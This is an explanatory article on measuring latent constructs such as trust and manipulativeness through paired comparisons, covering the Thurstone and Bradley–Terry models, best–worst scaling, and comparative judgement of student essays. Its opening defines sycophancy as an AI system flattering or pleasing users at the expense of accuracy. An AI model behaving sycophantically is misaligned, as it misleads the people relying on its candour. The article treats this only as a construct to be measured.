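# Measuring Trust, Manipulativeness and Other Latent Constructs Through Paired Comparisons

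## Latent constructs, rating scales and paired comparisons

A latent construct is a property that researchers infer from judgments or behaviour because they cannot observe it directly. Trust, manipulativeness and sycophancy are examples. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or please the user even when this makes it less accurate or candid. To measure how manipulative a chatbot's reply is, researchers collect judgments from people or from AI judges, which are language models prompted to rate or compare texts in place of a human rater.

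Researchers can ask raters to judge a latent property in two ways. On a rating scale, the rater looks at each item alone and gives it a number, such as 1 to 7, or a labelled category. In a paired comparison, the rater looks at two items and picks the one that has more of the property. A statistical model then turns many such picks into a score for each item.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out a theory of paired comparison in 1927 in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, with handwriting specimens and children's drawings among his examples. Rensis Likert introduced the agree–disagree scale five years later. Researchers have since used comparisons to measure the quality of essays, the attractiveness of faces and the unpleasantness of sounds, and AI developers now collect hundreds of thousands of them to train and rank chatbots. Whether comparisons measure a construct better than ratings do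 depends partly on the construct and partly on what "better" means.

### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable to the extent that it would give the same result with other raters or on another occasion, and valid to the extent that it captures the construct its makers intended to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of AI judges, links each property to a kind of error. Random error scatters repeated measurements and so lowers reliability, while systematic error pushes them all in the same direction and lowers validity. Adding raters averages out random error but does not reduce systematic error. If a thousand people all mistake politeness for honesty, their combined honesty score will be stable but wrong.

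In its simplest form a reliability coefficient is a share of variance:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

True variance here means how widely the items really differ on the construct. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that the reliability coefficient therefore depends on the items as well as on the judge. If raters' errors have a variance of 1, their reliability is 0.8 on texts with a true variance of 4, but only 0.5 on a more uniform batch with a true variance of 1, even though they judge both equally well. A fair test of ratings against paired comparisons therefore needs to use the same items for both. Scale separation reliability, which education researchers often report for comparison data, is also a ratio of true to observed variance and has the same weakness.

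Validity is harder to check, because there is no true manipulativeness score to compare the measure with. The classic treatment, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the abilities of AI models as constructs in the same sense.

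To show how to check what a test measures, Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation, but the claim that it measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X could just as well measure academic ambition. In their example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. This pattern fits anxiety and not ambition, though no single correlation is conclusive and later evidence could change the interpretation.

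*The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), which looks at measurement in economics, lists trust among the concepts whose construct validity is much more contested than that of prices or schooling. In *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, Bandalos (2018) concedes that no definition of validity satisfies everyone, and adopts one that ties validity to a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. This definition is helpful for paired comparisons because scores that are good enough to rank ten replies may be useless for deciding which of them to block.

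AI judges can be reliable without being valid. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven AI judges assess whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed, and then edited the claims. Some edits changed only wording or layout and should have left the verdict unchanged. Others changed the substance, for instance by turning a method that may help in one basin into a method that helps in all basins, and should have changed the verdict. Human annotators, not AI models, decided which edits made a claim stronger. Compared at a setting where they were at least 90% stable under cosmetic edits, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of cosmetic edits but changed it after only 31.9% of substantive ones. Chen and colleagues liken such a judge to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading, which would pass any test that measured only consistency.

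### Where rating scales go wrong

Ratings require only one judgment per item, and everyone knows how to give them. But each rater decides what a 5 means.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, list common problems with rating scales. Two raters who feel the same about the word "good" may give it different scores for positivity, such as 7 and 8 on a scale from 1 to 9. Raters also favour different parts of the scale, with some staying near the middle and others near the ends. If the scale is coarse, raters have to give the same score to items they see as different, and if it is very fine, they may make distinctions they cannot repeat.

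Rating scales lose information when a rater gives many items the same score. If a rater gives nine replies out of ten a 2 for manipulativeness, those nine are tied, and no later arithmetic on that rater's scores will separate them. According to Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, one of the main attractions of paired comparisons is that people can often tell apart two items they would have put in the same category.

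It is possible to measure how differently two raters use a scale. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) divided the overlap between two annotators' score ranges by the full span the two ranges covered. If one rater stays between 1 and 5 and another between 3 and 7, they share 2 points out of 6, an overlap of one third. Annotators differed less in their use of the scale on a collection of summaries that varied more in quality, perhaps because obvious differences pushed them to use more of it. On that collection, ratings did better than the comparison format tested against them. Differences in scale use therefore do the most harm when the items are hard to tell apart.

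Annotators' use of a rating scale can also drift. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) describes how annotators may reinterpret part of the scale after seeing more examples, so that an early 4 and a late 4 no longer mean the same thing. Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured a similar effect by asking the same workers to rate 180 words and phrases twice on a scale from −4 to 4, at intervals from a few minutes to a few days. The second rating differed from the first in 37% of cases, by 1.27 points on average, and changes became more common as the interval grew.

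Most of the ratings did not change, and the changes were mostly small, so that figure should not be given too much weight. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had twenty workers rate every term, and the averages correlated 0.94 and 0.96 with those of two earlier rating studies. Averaging over enough people hides much of the inconsistency in individual ratings, which is a more serious problem for projects with only three or five raters per item.

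Paired comparisons eliminate the problem of some raters giving lower scores than others across the board. Suppose Rita gives reply A a 6 for manipulativeness and reply B a 4, while Sam, who tends to give lower scores, gives A a 4 and B a 2. Asked which reply is more manipulative, both would pick A.

| | Reply A | Reply B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rita | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Sam | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Sam's numbers sit 2 points below Rita's throughout. Ask each of them which reply is more manipulative and both say A. Treat every rating as the item's value plus the rater's habit, and the habit drops out of the difference:

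(A + habit) − (B + habit) = A − B

Ratings, by contrast, become misleading when raters see different items. If only Sam rates A and only Rita rates B, both replies get a 4 and look equally manipulative. A researcher can subtract each rater's average, but that helps only if the raters saw similar batches.

Paired comparisons are also robust to raters who stretch or compress the scale, because 5 − 3 and 7 − 1 have the same sign, and to slow drift, because the rater judges both items at the same time. They don't remove biases toward particular features of the items. A rater who finds long replies more trustworthy will also prefer the longer reply in a pair. Chen and colleagues gave a simple predictor only the surface form of paired chatbot replies, and it reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a public collection of such comparisons.

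Asking how much more manipulative A is than B, "slightly" or "much", brings back the scale habits that paired comparisons help avoid. Cattelan describes how people who give graded comparisons may use only some of the available grades, so the model needs extra parameters to account for this.

### Thurstone's model

A choice between two items shows only their order. Thurstone found a way to derive the distance between them from inconsistency in repeated choices. An observer who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions will sometimes pick one and sometimes the other. Thurstone therefore assumed that the impression an item evokes varies from occasion to occasion, following a normal distribution (a bell curve) around a typical value, which is the item's place on the scale. In his model, the observer picks whichever item evokes the larger impression at that moment.

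If two items lie far apart, their bell curves hardly overlap and the same item nearly always wins. If they lie close together, the result approaches a coin toss. The proportion of wins therefore reveals the distance. In full:

S(A) − S(B) = z × √[σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2r σ(A) σ(B)]

S(A) and S(B) are the scale values of A and B, and z is the normal score of the proportion of judgments that picked A. It is 0 when half the judgments favour A and 0.84 when 80% do. The two σ's are the spreads of the impressions of A and B, and r is the correlation between those impressions within one judgment.

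The spread σ represents an item's ambiguity, and it is large when the item strikes people very differently on different occasions. Thurstone gave two reasons why r might differ from zero. An observer in a generous mood will see more excellence than usual in both specimens, which makes r positive. Like the rater's habit in the example of Rita and Sam, this generosity cancels when the specimens are compared. But a very fine specimen may also make its neighbour look worse, which makes r negative and exaggerates the gap between them. Comparisons can introduce this contrast effect, which ratings of isolated items largely avoid. Thurstone expected it to be slight for complex items such as handwriting.

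With a separate r for every pair, the equation has more unknowns than any set of data can determine. Thurstone therefore listed five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. The simplest is Case V, which sets r to zero and gives every item the same spread. With that spread as the unit of measurement, what remains is

S(A) − S(B) = 1.414 × z

where 1.414 is the square root of 2. Thurstone himself thought this version fit only for "rather coarse scaling", and it is easy to see why. Suppose A and B are 1.19 units apart. If both have a spread of 1, A wins 80% of the time. Now let B be ambiguous, a sarcastic reply for example, with a spread of 2. The distance is the same, but A wins only about 70% of the time, and an analyst who relies on Case V will place the replies 0.75 units apart.

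Thurstone's law of comparative judgment does not require a right answer. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he explained that its proportions are proportions of similar judgments, and that no objective standard exists for calling them correct. The law can therefore be applied to attributes that have no physical measure, such as trust or manipulativeness. However, a good fit shows only that raters agree in an orderly way, and they may be judging something other than the intended attribute.

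### The Bradley–Terry model

Most recent work on comparisons, including nearly all of it in AI, uses a close cousin of Thurstone's model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised it in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, a for item A and b for item B, and

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

An item of strength 4 thus beats an item of strength 1 in 80% of comparisons. It is usually more convenient to take logarithms and call the result the item's score:

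ln[P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = score(A) − score(B)

The left-hand side is the log-odds that A wins. A gap of 0 between two scores means even odds, and a gap of 1.39 means odds of 4 to 1.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect more than twenty separate justifications for this formula. One of them shows how it relates to Thurstone's. When an impression arises from many small stimuli, it will be roughly normally distributed if it is their average, which leads to Thurstone's model. If it is instead the strongest of them, it will typically follow a Gumbel distribution, which leads to the Bradley–Terry model. Either account could apply to manipulativeness, since a reader might weigh up a whole reply or react to its single worst line. The choice makes little practical difference, as Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models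 usually fit data almost equally well.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI developers train a reward model, a network that scores chatbot replies, so that the difference between two scores gives the log-odds that people prefer one reply to the other. The AI industry also uses the Bradley–Terry formula to rank chatbots against each other, with users' votes as the data.

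### A worked example

Ten raters compare three chatbot replies. Eight judge A more manipulative than B, and seven judge B more manipulative than C. Nobody has compared A with C, but both models can predict the result because they place the replies on a line, where the distance from A to C is the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

| Pair | Share picking the first | Odds | Log-odds | Normal score z |
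|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80% | 4.00 | 1.39 | 0.84 |
| B and C | 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| A and C, predicted | 90% (Bradley–Terry), 91% (Thurstone) | 9.33 | 2.23 | 1.37 |

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds gaps add, so the odds multiply: 4 × 2.33 = 9.33, and 9.33 / 10.33 is about 90%. (The log-odds sum to 2.23 rather than 2.24 because of rounding.) In Thurstone's Case V, the normal scores add up to 1.37, which corresponds to about 91% under a normal curve.

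Real data can fit the Bradley–Terry model closely. Cattelan uses a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared pairs of foreign business schools and said where they would rather spend a semester. With undecided answers split evenly, 66% preferred London to Paris and 72% preferred Paris to Stockholm. From these two figures, the model predicts that 83% would prefer London to Stockholm, and the survey result was 86%.

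Now suppose that the ten raters do compare A with C, and only six of them pick A. The order is still A, B, C, with no intransitive cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but the distances no longer fit. Both models imply what Cattelan calls strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B (80%) and B beats C (70%). The observed 60% is below both figures, so no three points on a line can reproduce all three results under either model. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives 67% for A over B, 57% for B over C and 73% for A over C, compared with the observed 80%, 70% and 60%.

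With ten raters, the poor fit might be due to chance. If the model is true and the thirty judgments are independent, the probability of a fit at least this poor is roughly one in eight by a likelihood ratio test. With a hundred raters and the same percentages, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

Two other explanations would remain. Raters may attend to different things in different pairs. For example, A and B may differ mainly in flattery, while A and C may differ mainly in how hard they press the user to decide at once. Or each rater may be consistent but disagree with the others. Suppose five of them rank the replies A, B, C from most to least manipulative, one ranks them A, C, B, two rank them B, C, A and two rank them C, A, B. Then exactly 8 of the ten pick A over B, 7 pick B over C and 6 pick A over C. So the 60% is a reason to look at individual raters before concluding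 that any of them is confused.

With a small sample, the model may also be unable to give every item a finite score. If all ten raters had picked A over B, and A had won its other comparisons too, the log-odds would be infinite. Hamilton and colleagues state that scores are finite only if, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Analysts whose data don't meet this condition have to add a correction that pulls extreme scores towards the rest.

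### Best–worst scaling

When every item is compared with every other, the number of pairs grows quickly. Twenty replies make 190 pairs, and the 3,207 words and phrases in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study would make over five million. Best–worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere developed around 1990, gets more information from each question. The rater sees a small set of items, usually four, and picks the one with the most of the property and the one with the least.

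If a rater sees five replies, A to E, and picks A as the most manipulative and E as the least, those two choices settle seven of the ten possible pairs. A ranks above the other four, and B, C and D each rank above E. The order among B, C and D remains unknown. In general, a set of k items yields 2k − 3 of its k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so four items give 5 of 6 and six items give 9 of 15. Larger sets require the rater to keep more in mind at once, which hardly matters with single words but may matter a lot with whole conversations.

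The usual score is a simple count:

score = (times picked as most − times picked as least) / times shown

The best–worst score runs from −1 to 1. A reply that appears in eight sets and is picked five times as most manipulative and once as least scores (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. Kiritchenko and Mohammad arranged their terms so that each appeared in eight different sets of four, which required two sets per term, or 6,414 sets in all.

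Best–worst scaling needs far fewer judgments than comparing all five million pairs, but this overstates its advantage a little because paired comparison does not need every pair either. Fang and colleagues explain that the comparisons only have to link all the items into one connected network, and that large data sets typically contain a small fraction of the possible pairs. It would take an experiment to find out which format gives more information for the same amount of raters' time.

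An analyst who enters the seven implied pairs into a Bradley–Terry model as independent judgments overstates the evidence, because the rater made only two decisions. A related problem, which Cattelan raises about choices from sets in general, is that the paired comparisons never took place, so nobody can observe an inconsistency among them. A rater who picks A as most and E as least cannot produce a cycle within that set, even if comparing the pairs separately would have revealed one.

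### What the models take for granted

Scoring items from paired comparisons assumes that the property has a single dimension. Thurstone (1929), in *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, wrote that "a measurement describes only one attribute of the object", and compared the alternative to describing a table by counting its legs. With this assumption, far fewer numbers are needed. Twenty items form 190 pairs, each with its own winning percentage, and the Bradley–Terry model reproduces all 190 percentages from 19 free numbers. If the property has several parts that do not vary together, as flattery and pressure may not, those 19 numbers cannot fully represent the raters' judgments. Fang and colleagues point out that in the extreme case of rock–paper–scissors, no set of scores can represent the results.

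The basic models also assume that all raters share this dimension and differ only by chance. Thurstone built the law for one observer who judges the same pair many times, and he was uneasy about applying it to a group. He thought doing so was safe for practical purposes "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular elements of a specimen. That may be true of handwriting, but raters may split over political texts, or over replies that one reader finds caring and another finds creepy. The split may then be the most interesting result, and a single score per item averages it away. Statisticians have models that allow for several kinds of rater.

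Independence is the assumption that studies break most often. When one person compares A with B and then A with C, a dislike of A's tone affects both answers, so thirty judgments from ten people contain less information than thirty judgments from thirty people. Cattelan's review is largely about models that allow for this dependence, which are more realistic but much harder to fit. Fang and colleagues add an easily overlooked condition, that the choice of which items to compare should not depend on the items' strengths. Researchers violate this condition when they use early results to choose later pairings.

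### What comparisons cannot tell

The gap between two items' scores measures how consistently raters tell them apart, which may not match how much the items differ. For example, if one reply is a copy of another with a manipulative sentence added, nearly every rater will pick the copy as more manipulative, because nothing else distinguishes the two, and the estimated gap will be wide. Two unrelated replies might differ far more in manipulativeness and still split the raters 70 to 30, because their many other differences make them harder to compare.

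A more basic limit is that the scores have no natural zero. Adding 100 to every score in the worked example changes none of the differences or predicted percentages. By convention, analysts make the scores sum to zero or set one item to zero. With C at 0, B scores 0.85 and A scores 2.23, but this does not mean that C is free of manipulation. The ten raters could make exactly the same picks whether all three replies were harmless or all three were appalling. Cattelan notes that two people can give identical sets of preferences even if one likes every item and the other likes none.

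A rating scale can record a judgment about a single item, which a paired comparison cannot. Kiritchenko and Mohammad labelled the midpoint of their scale "not at all positive or negative", so a worker who chose it was judging that one word in isolation. Similarly, if the lowest label on a scale is "not manipulative", a rater who chooses it is judging that reply on its own. Raters will disagree about where the label begins to apply, and their ratings will have all the faults described above.

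Paired comparisons can rank ten versions of a chatbot from least to most manipulative, but they cannot show whether even the least manipulative one is fit to release. They also cannot show whether this year's versions are better than last year's unless at least one item appears in both studies and links the two sets of scores. Cattelan notes that researchers need further experiments or further assumptions to recover an absolute level. One way is to include anchor items, which are replies whose level they have already established by other means.

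## Judging student work by comparison instead of by marks

An examiner who gives an essay 27 out of 40 is using a rating scale with unusually detailed labels. Pupils in England write such essays for GCSE English Language, an exam they take at about 16. To mark vocabulary, sentence structure and spelling, the examiner first chooses one of four levels. The highest calls for "an ambitious range of sentence structures" and is worth 13 to 16 marks, so the examiner then picks one of those four marks. The examiner makes a similar pair of decisions for content and organisation. Teachers call written criteria like these a rubric or mark scheme. Walland and Benton (2026) explain in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* that applying one takes so long that exam boards in England usually have only one person mark each essay. The result then depends on how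 severe that person is and what they like.

Comparative judgement is education researchers' name for building a measurement scale from many paired comparisons. It replaces both the marks and the rubric.

### The procedure

*Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) describes how to run a comparative judgement exercise. The organisers remove the names from the students' scripts, scan them and load them onto a website. A teacher sees two scripts and picks the one that better answers a broad question, such as which is the better writing or which shows the best conceptual understanding. The next pair then appears. Teachers usually get no training. In Walland and Benton's trial, the instructions told examiners that gut reaction was fine and that they did not have to justify their choices. Other teachers judge other pairs, so each script is compared with many others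 and seen by several people. The organisers then fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the choices, which gives every script a score.

Each score comes with a standard error, a measure of its precision:

standard error = 1 / √[sum of p(1 − p) over all the script's comparisons]

Here p is the fitted model's probability that the script wins a given comparison. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even match and only 0.08 when one side has a 91% chance of winning, so the even match adds about three times as much information. Twenty even matches give a standard error of 0.45, on a scale where scores typically have a standard deviation of about 2.5.

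Jones and Davies recommend the method for work that people have to judge as a whole, and advise against it for spelling tests or multiple-choice papers, which have right answers. They also recommend varied scripts, because large differences between scripts make the choices easier and the scores more reliable. This is sound practical advice, although varied items raise any reliability coefficient.

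The organisers can also calculate how often each judge's choices contradict the fitted scores. If one judge contradicts them unusually often, the organisers can delete that "misfitting" judge's choices and recalculate the scores. The judge may have been careless, or may have had a different idea of good work.

### Two estimates of reliability

The coefficient that researchers report most often is scale separation reliability:

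scale separation reliability = (variance of the scores − mean squared standard error) / variance of the scores

If the scores have a variance of 4 and the squared standard errors average 0.6, the coefficient is (4 − 0.6) / 4 = .85. It estimates the share of the variance in the scores that is not estimation error. However, the standard errors come from the fitted model, which assumes that all judges share one scale.

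Split-halves reliability needs no such assumption. The analyst randomly divides the judges into two groups, fits the model to each group's choices separately and correlates the two sets of scores. The analyst repeats this with new random splits, typically 100 times, and reports the median correlation. This estimates how well two independent panels, each half the size of the real one, would agree. It underestimates the reliability of the full panel, which makes twice as many comparisons.

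Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, obtained the raw choices from 101 comparative judgement exercises, about three quarters of them in education, and calculated both coefficients for each. The median was .91 for scale separation reliability and .79 for split-halves reliability. The first exceeded .70, the usual threshold, in 95% of the exercises and the second in only 67%.

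Halving the panel accounts for most of the typical gap. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction for tests split in half, turns a correlation r into 2r / (1 + r), which raises .79 to .88. Its derivation assumes a test made up of separate questions rather than a set of comparisons, but Kinnear and colleagues found that it brought the two measures much closer together.

Correcting the split-halves reliability does not close every gap between it and the scale separation reliability. In the dataset with the lowest split-halves reliability, .26, the scale separation reliability was a respectable .76. Correcting .26 gives only .41. The judges were nine novices, and when a group that small disagrees about what to look for, the scores depend heavily on which judges are in each half. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022), in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*,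 list inconsistency between judges among the conditions in which scale separation reliability can be too high.

Kinnear and colleagues recommend aiming for a scale separation reliability of at least .8 instead of the usual .7. They based this on the 64 datasets whose organisers had not chosen pairs adaptively. For each dataset, they split the judges in two, calculated scale separation reliability from one half, and compared it with the correlation between the halves, known as split-halves reliability. The correlation exceeded .7 in 32 of the 35 datasets where scale separation reliability exceeded .8. Because of the three exceptions, they advise calculating split-halves reliability as well when the material is new or hard to judge, as it surely would be in a first attempt to compare chatbot replies for manipulativeness.

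### How many comparisons are needed

Kinnear and colleagues advise collecting ten comparisons per item, meaning that the total number of comparisons should be ten times the number of items. For 40 essays, that makes 400 comparisons. Because each comparison involves two essays, each essay appears in about 20 comparisons rather than 10.

Other researchers count how many comparisons each performance appears in. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019) analysed 49 assessments in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* and found that a reliability of .70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per performance, and .90 took 26 to 37. Crompvoets and colleagues used simulated data and recommended 41, because it takes many comparisons to estimate the variance of the scores accurately.

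| | Aim | Appearances of each item | Total comparisons ÷ items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verhavert and colleagues | reliability of .70 | 10–14 | 5–7 |
| Kinnear and colleagues | reliability of .80 | 20 | 10 |
| Verhavert and colleagues | reliability of .90 | 26–37 | 13–18.5 |
| Crompvoets and colleagues | an accurate estimate of reliability | 41 | about 20 |

In the same units, the two meta-analyses agree well. Kinnear and colleagues' ten falls between the two levels that Verhavert and colleagues gave.

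None of these numbers guarantees a reliable scale. Across the 64 non-adaptive datasets, the number of appearances explained only 28% of the variation in scale separation reliability. Verhavert and colleagues found that exercises judged by experts or fellow students were more likely than those judged by novices to reach the point where further comparisons hardly raise reliability. It is also unclear whether ten comparisons per item are enough for very large collections. For a thousand scripts, that means 10,000 comparisons, which cover about 2% of the 499,500 possible pairs, and Kinnear and colleagues had too few datasets of that size to check.

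### Why adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Adaptive comparative judgement uses the results so far to pair scripts with similar scores, instead of pairing them at random, because close comparisons carry the most information. Its advocates reported very high reliability from few comparisons. But the method breaks the condition, mentioned earlier, that the choice of pairs should not depend on the items' strengths.

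Suppose judges compare sixteen equally good essays in pairs by tossing a coin, and each round after the first pairs essays with the same number of wins. After four rounds, one essay will have won every time, always against an opponent that was unbeaten until then, and another will have lost every time. In the model, a win over a winner counts as better evidence of quality than a win over an average essay, so the sixteen scores spread widely even though the essays are equally good.

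More rounds do little to correct the error. Under random pairing, an essay that was lucky early on would next face ordinary opponents, win about half the time, and drop back towards the middle. Under adaptive pairing, it faces other essays with high scores. Winning half of those comparisons is consistent with a high score, so the essay stays near the top. The even matches also keep the standard errors small. Scale separation reliability therefore rises, because the variance of the scores goes up and the error that the formula subtracts goes down.

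Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce reliability coefficients above .8 from random data. Bramley and Vitello then tested the effect on real judges with 150 GCSE English essays. One panel compared adaptively chosen pairs, with about 14 comparisons per essay, and a separate panel compared random pairs, with about 13. The adaptive exercise had a reported reliability of .97 and the random one .72. To measure how much adaptive pairing had exaggerated the spread of scores, they also had judges compare every possible pair within a subset of the essays. Correcting for the exaggerated spread reduced the adaptive reliability from .97 to .84.

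The corrected figure is still higher than .72, so adaptive pairing may make the scores more precise. If so, the added precision did not make them correlate better with other measures of the same students. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, report that the adaptive scores correlated .51 with the students' English coursework and .58 with their English Literature results, while the random-pair scores, supposedly much less reliable, correlated .57 and .61.

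The inflation also appears across studies. Kinnear and colleagues found that, among exercises in which each item appeared fewer than 52 times, scale separation reliability averaged .92 with adaptive pairing and .85 without. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), concerns about inflation led one company, Digital Assess, to make its pairing less adaptive, and the largest platform, No More Marking, to stop investigating its own adaptive scheme. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* reports that the developers of the original adaptive software later changed their algorithm in response to Bramley's criticism. Jones and Davies advise choosing pairs at random.

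### Better judgments or just more of them?

In a comparative judgement exercise, a dozen judges may see the same script, while an ordinary exam script gets one marker. If the comparisons give better scores, the reason could be that people compare better than they rate, or only that more people have looked at each script. Benton and Gallacher, researchers at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, found a way to separate the two explanations.

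Benton and Gallacher used the 150 essays from Bramley and Vitello's experiment, which 17 other examiners had also marked in the traditional way. They used these marks to simulate the random-pair exercise. For each pair that a judge had compared in the real exercise, they looked up the marks that one of the 17 examiners had given the two essays and declared the essay with the higher mark the winner, choosing at random if the marks were tied. They then ran these simulated choices through the same model. Both exercises therefore had the same number of judgments and the same statistical analysis, but only in the real one had people compared the essays.

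Reliability coefficients from marks and from comparisons are on different scales, so Benton and Gallacher judged each method by how well its scores predicted the students' coursework and literature results.

| Method | Judgments per essay | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real comparisons, random pairs | 13.4 | 23.5 | .57 | .61 |
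| Comparisons built from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 | .56 | .65 |
| One mark | 1 | 7 | .48 | .54 |
| One mark, adjusted for the marker | 1 | 7 | .51 | .58 |
| Two marks, averaged | 2 | 14 | .56 | .62 |
| Two marks, adjusted and averaged | 2 | 14 | .58 | .65 |
| Seventeen marks, averaged | 17 | 119 | .66 | .74 |

Real comparisons predicted the other results better than a single mark did, by about the same margin that Steedle and Ferrara (2016) found in *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring*. But imitation comparisons predicted those results as well as real ones did, so putting two essays next to each other had not helped the examiners judge them.

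Part of comparison's advantage over a single mark came from the statistical analysis. Benton and Gallacher adjusted each examiner's marks for severity and spread by subtracting that examiner's average and dividing by their standard deviation. This alone closed almost half the gap between a single mark and the comparisons, and adding a second marker closed the rest.

Each correlation is based on fewer than 130 students, so differences of a few hundredths mean little, and these results cannot establish that marks are better. If anything, the design favoured the comparisons, because their judges were experienced markers of that exam paper, while the 17 examiners had never marked it before. The times are less certain, because the software recorded an average of 3.5 minutes per pair, but Benton and Gallacher had to estimate the seven minutes per mark from a questionnaire that covered two exam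 questions together.

The table also shows that turning marks into comparisons loses information. Averaged directly, the seventeen marks correlated .66 and .74 with the other results, whereas comparisons built from the same examiners' marks correlated only .56 and .65. These artificial comparisons used slightly fewer marks per essay, but they also kept only the order of each pair, so a two-mark gap counted the same as a twenty-mark gap.

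In *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, Ian Jones reanalysed published comparative judgement studies, scoring the work by counting wins instead of fitting a statistical model. This lowered reliability and validity in only about a fifth of cases. The model therefore seems to matter less than Benton and Gallacher's phrase "fancy statistics" suggests, perhaps because comparing two pieces of work already cancels out the judge's severity, leaving the model less to correct. The finding does not affect their main argument, which is about the number of judgments.

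Walland and Benton followed this up by asking which method makes the best use of examiners' time. They divided 450 GCSE English essays into three sets of 150 with matching marks. Fifteen experienced examiners compared pairs from the first set and ranked packs of ten from the second. Ten of them scored the third set with a simplified rubric, choosing a level for each of the two criteria but not an exact mark within it. Walland and Benton then checked how well each method's scores predicted students' marks for a similar essay in another exam.

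| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric, one marker | 1 | 149 | .60–.64 |
| Levels only | 3 | 157 | .71 |
| Paired comparison | 10 | 304 | .71 |
| Paired comparison | 18.7 | 568 | .74 |
| Ranking packs of ten | 7.5 | 381 | .64 |

Three quick ratings of an essay predicted the score on the other essay as well as placing each essay in ten comparisons did, and took about half the time. Examiners needed 3.1 minutes to choose levels for one essay and 3.7 minutes to compare two, so comparing was faster per essay, but a usable score required many more comparisons than ratings.

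The three methods that pooled several judgments did not differ significantly in predictive value, but each used different essays, so the study could have detected only large differences. The evidence that pooling helps is stronger, because both the three levels-only ratings and the full set of comparisons predicted significantly better than the single marks from the real exam. Ranking packs of ten had the highest reliability in the study, .92, but predicted little better than a single mark. Chance may partly explain the weak prediction, since even the original marks predicted slightly less well for that set of essays.

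How much time comparisons save depends on how long it takes to mark with a rubric. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) cites a study of primary-school writing in which the faster half of the judges averaged 3 minutes 15 seconds per pair, against an estimated 15 to 20 minutes to mark one script. Each comparison covers two scripts, so comparing every script ten times takes about as long as marking it once. In another study the paper cites, teachers took 33 seconds to compare two reports of a chemistry experiment and 51 seconds to mark one, so ten comparisons per report would take more than three times as long as marking. These figures exclude the time needed to write a rubric and to train and monitor markers, where comparisons may save the most.

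### Does expert agreement make the scores valid?

Without a rubric, the scores reflect whatever the judges had in mind. Some advocates see this as a strength. Alastair Pollitt, who did most to promote the method in England, asked whether agreement among many judges was not "the best evidence for validity we could ask for". On this view, experts can recognise good writing or real understanding, and a rubric only imposes somebody else's definition on them.

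Kelly and colleagues call this the "intrinsic validity" argument and reject it. They point out that researchers rarely define who counts as an expert. Pollitt suggested that parents, politicians and journalists could try judging, and that the organisers might leave out their choices if these disagreed too much with the other judges' choices. An expert would then be anyone who agrees with the other judges. Kelly and colleagues also see a contradiction in valuing diverse expert opinion while removing the judges who diverge most. If a school-leaver who has missed a university place asks why, the organisers can show only a list of the comparisons their work won and lost. More comparisons would not prove that the judges had chosen on proper grounds.

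They are just as sceptical of the claim that people are naturally better at comparing than at rating. Its supporters often quote the psychologist Donald Laming, who wrote that all judgments are comparisons, but tend to omit his next remark, that these comparisons are "little better than ordinal". They also often cite Thurstone, but his judges looked at handwriting samples and short statements that they could take in almost at once. Someone reading a second essay has to remember the first, and may end up measuring both against a private standard, as a marker does. That would help explain why Benton and Gallacher's imitation comparisons worked as well as real ones.

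Jones and Inglis (2023) replied in *The validity of comparative judgement*, which they published on a university blog because the journal that had published the critique does not print responses. They agree that intrinsic validity would be a weak basis for reforming exams, but deny ever having believed in it. They argue that if they had, they would have had no reason to spend years running validation studies.

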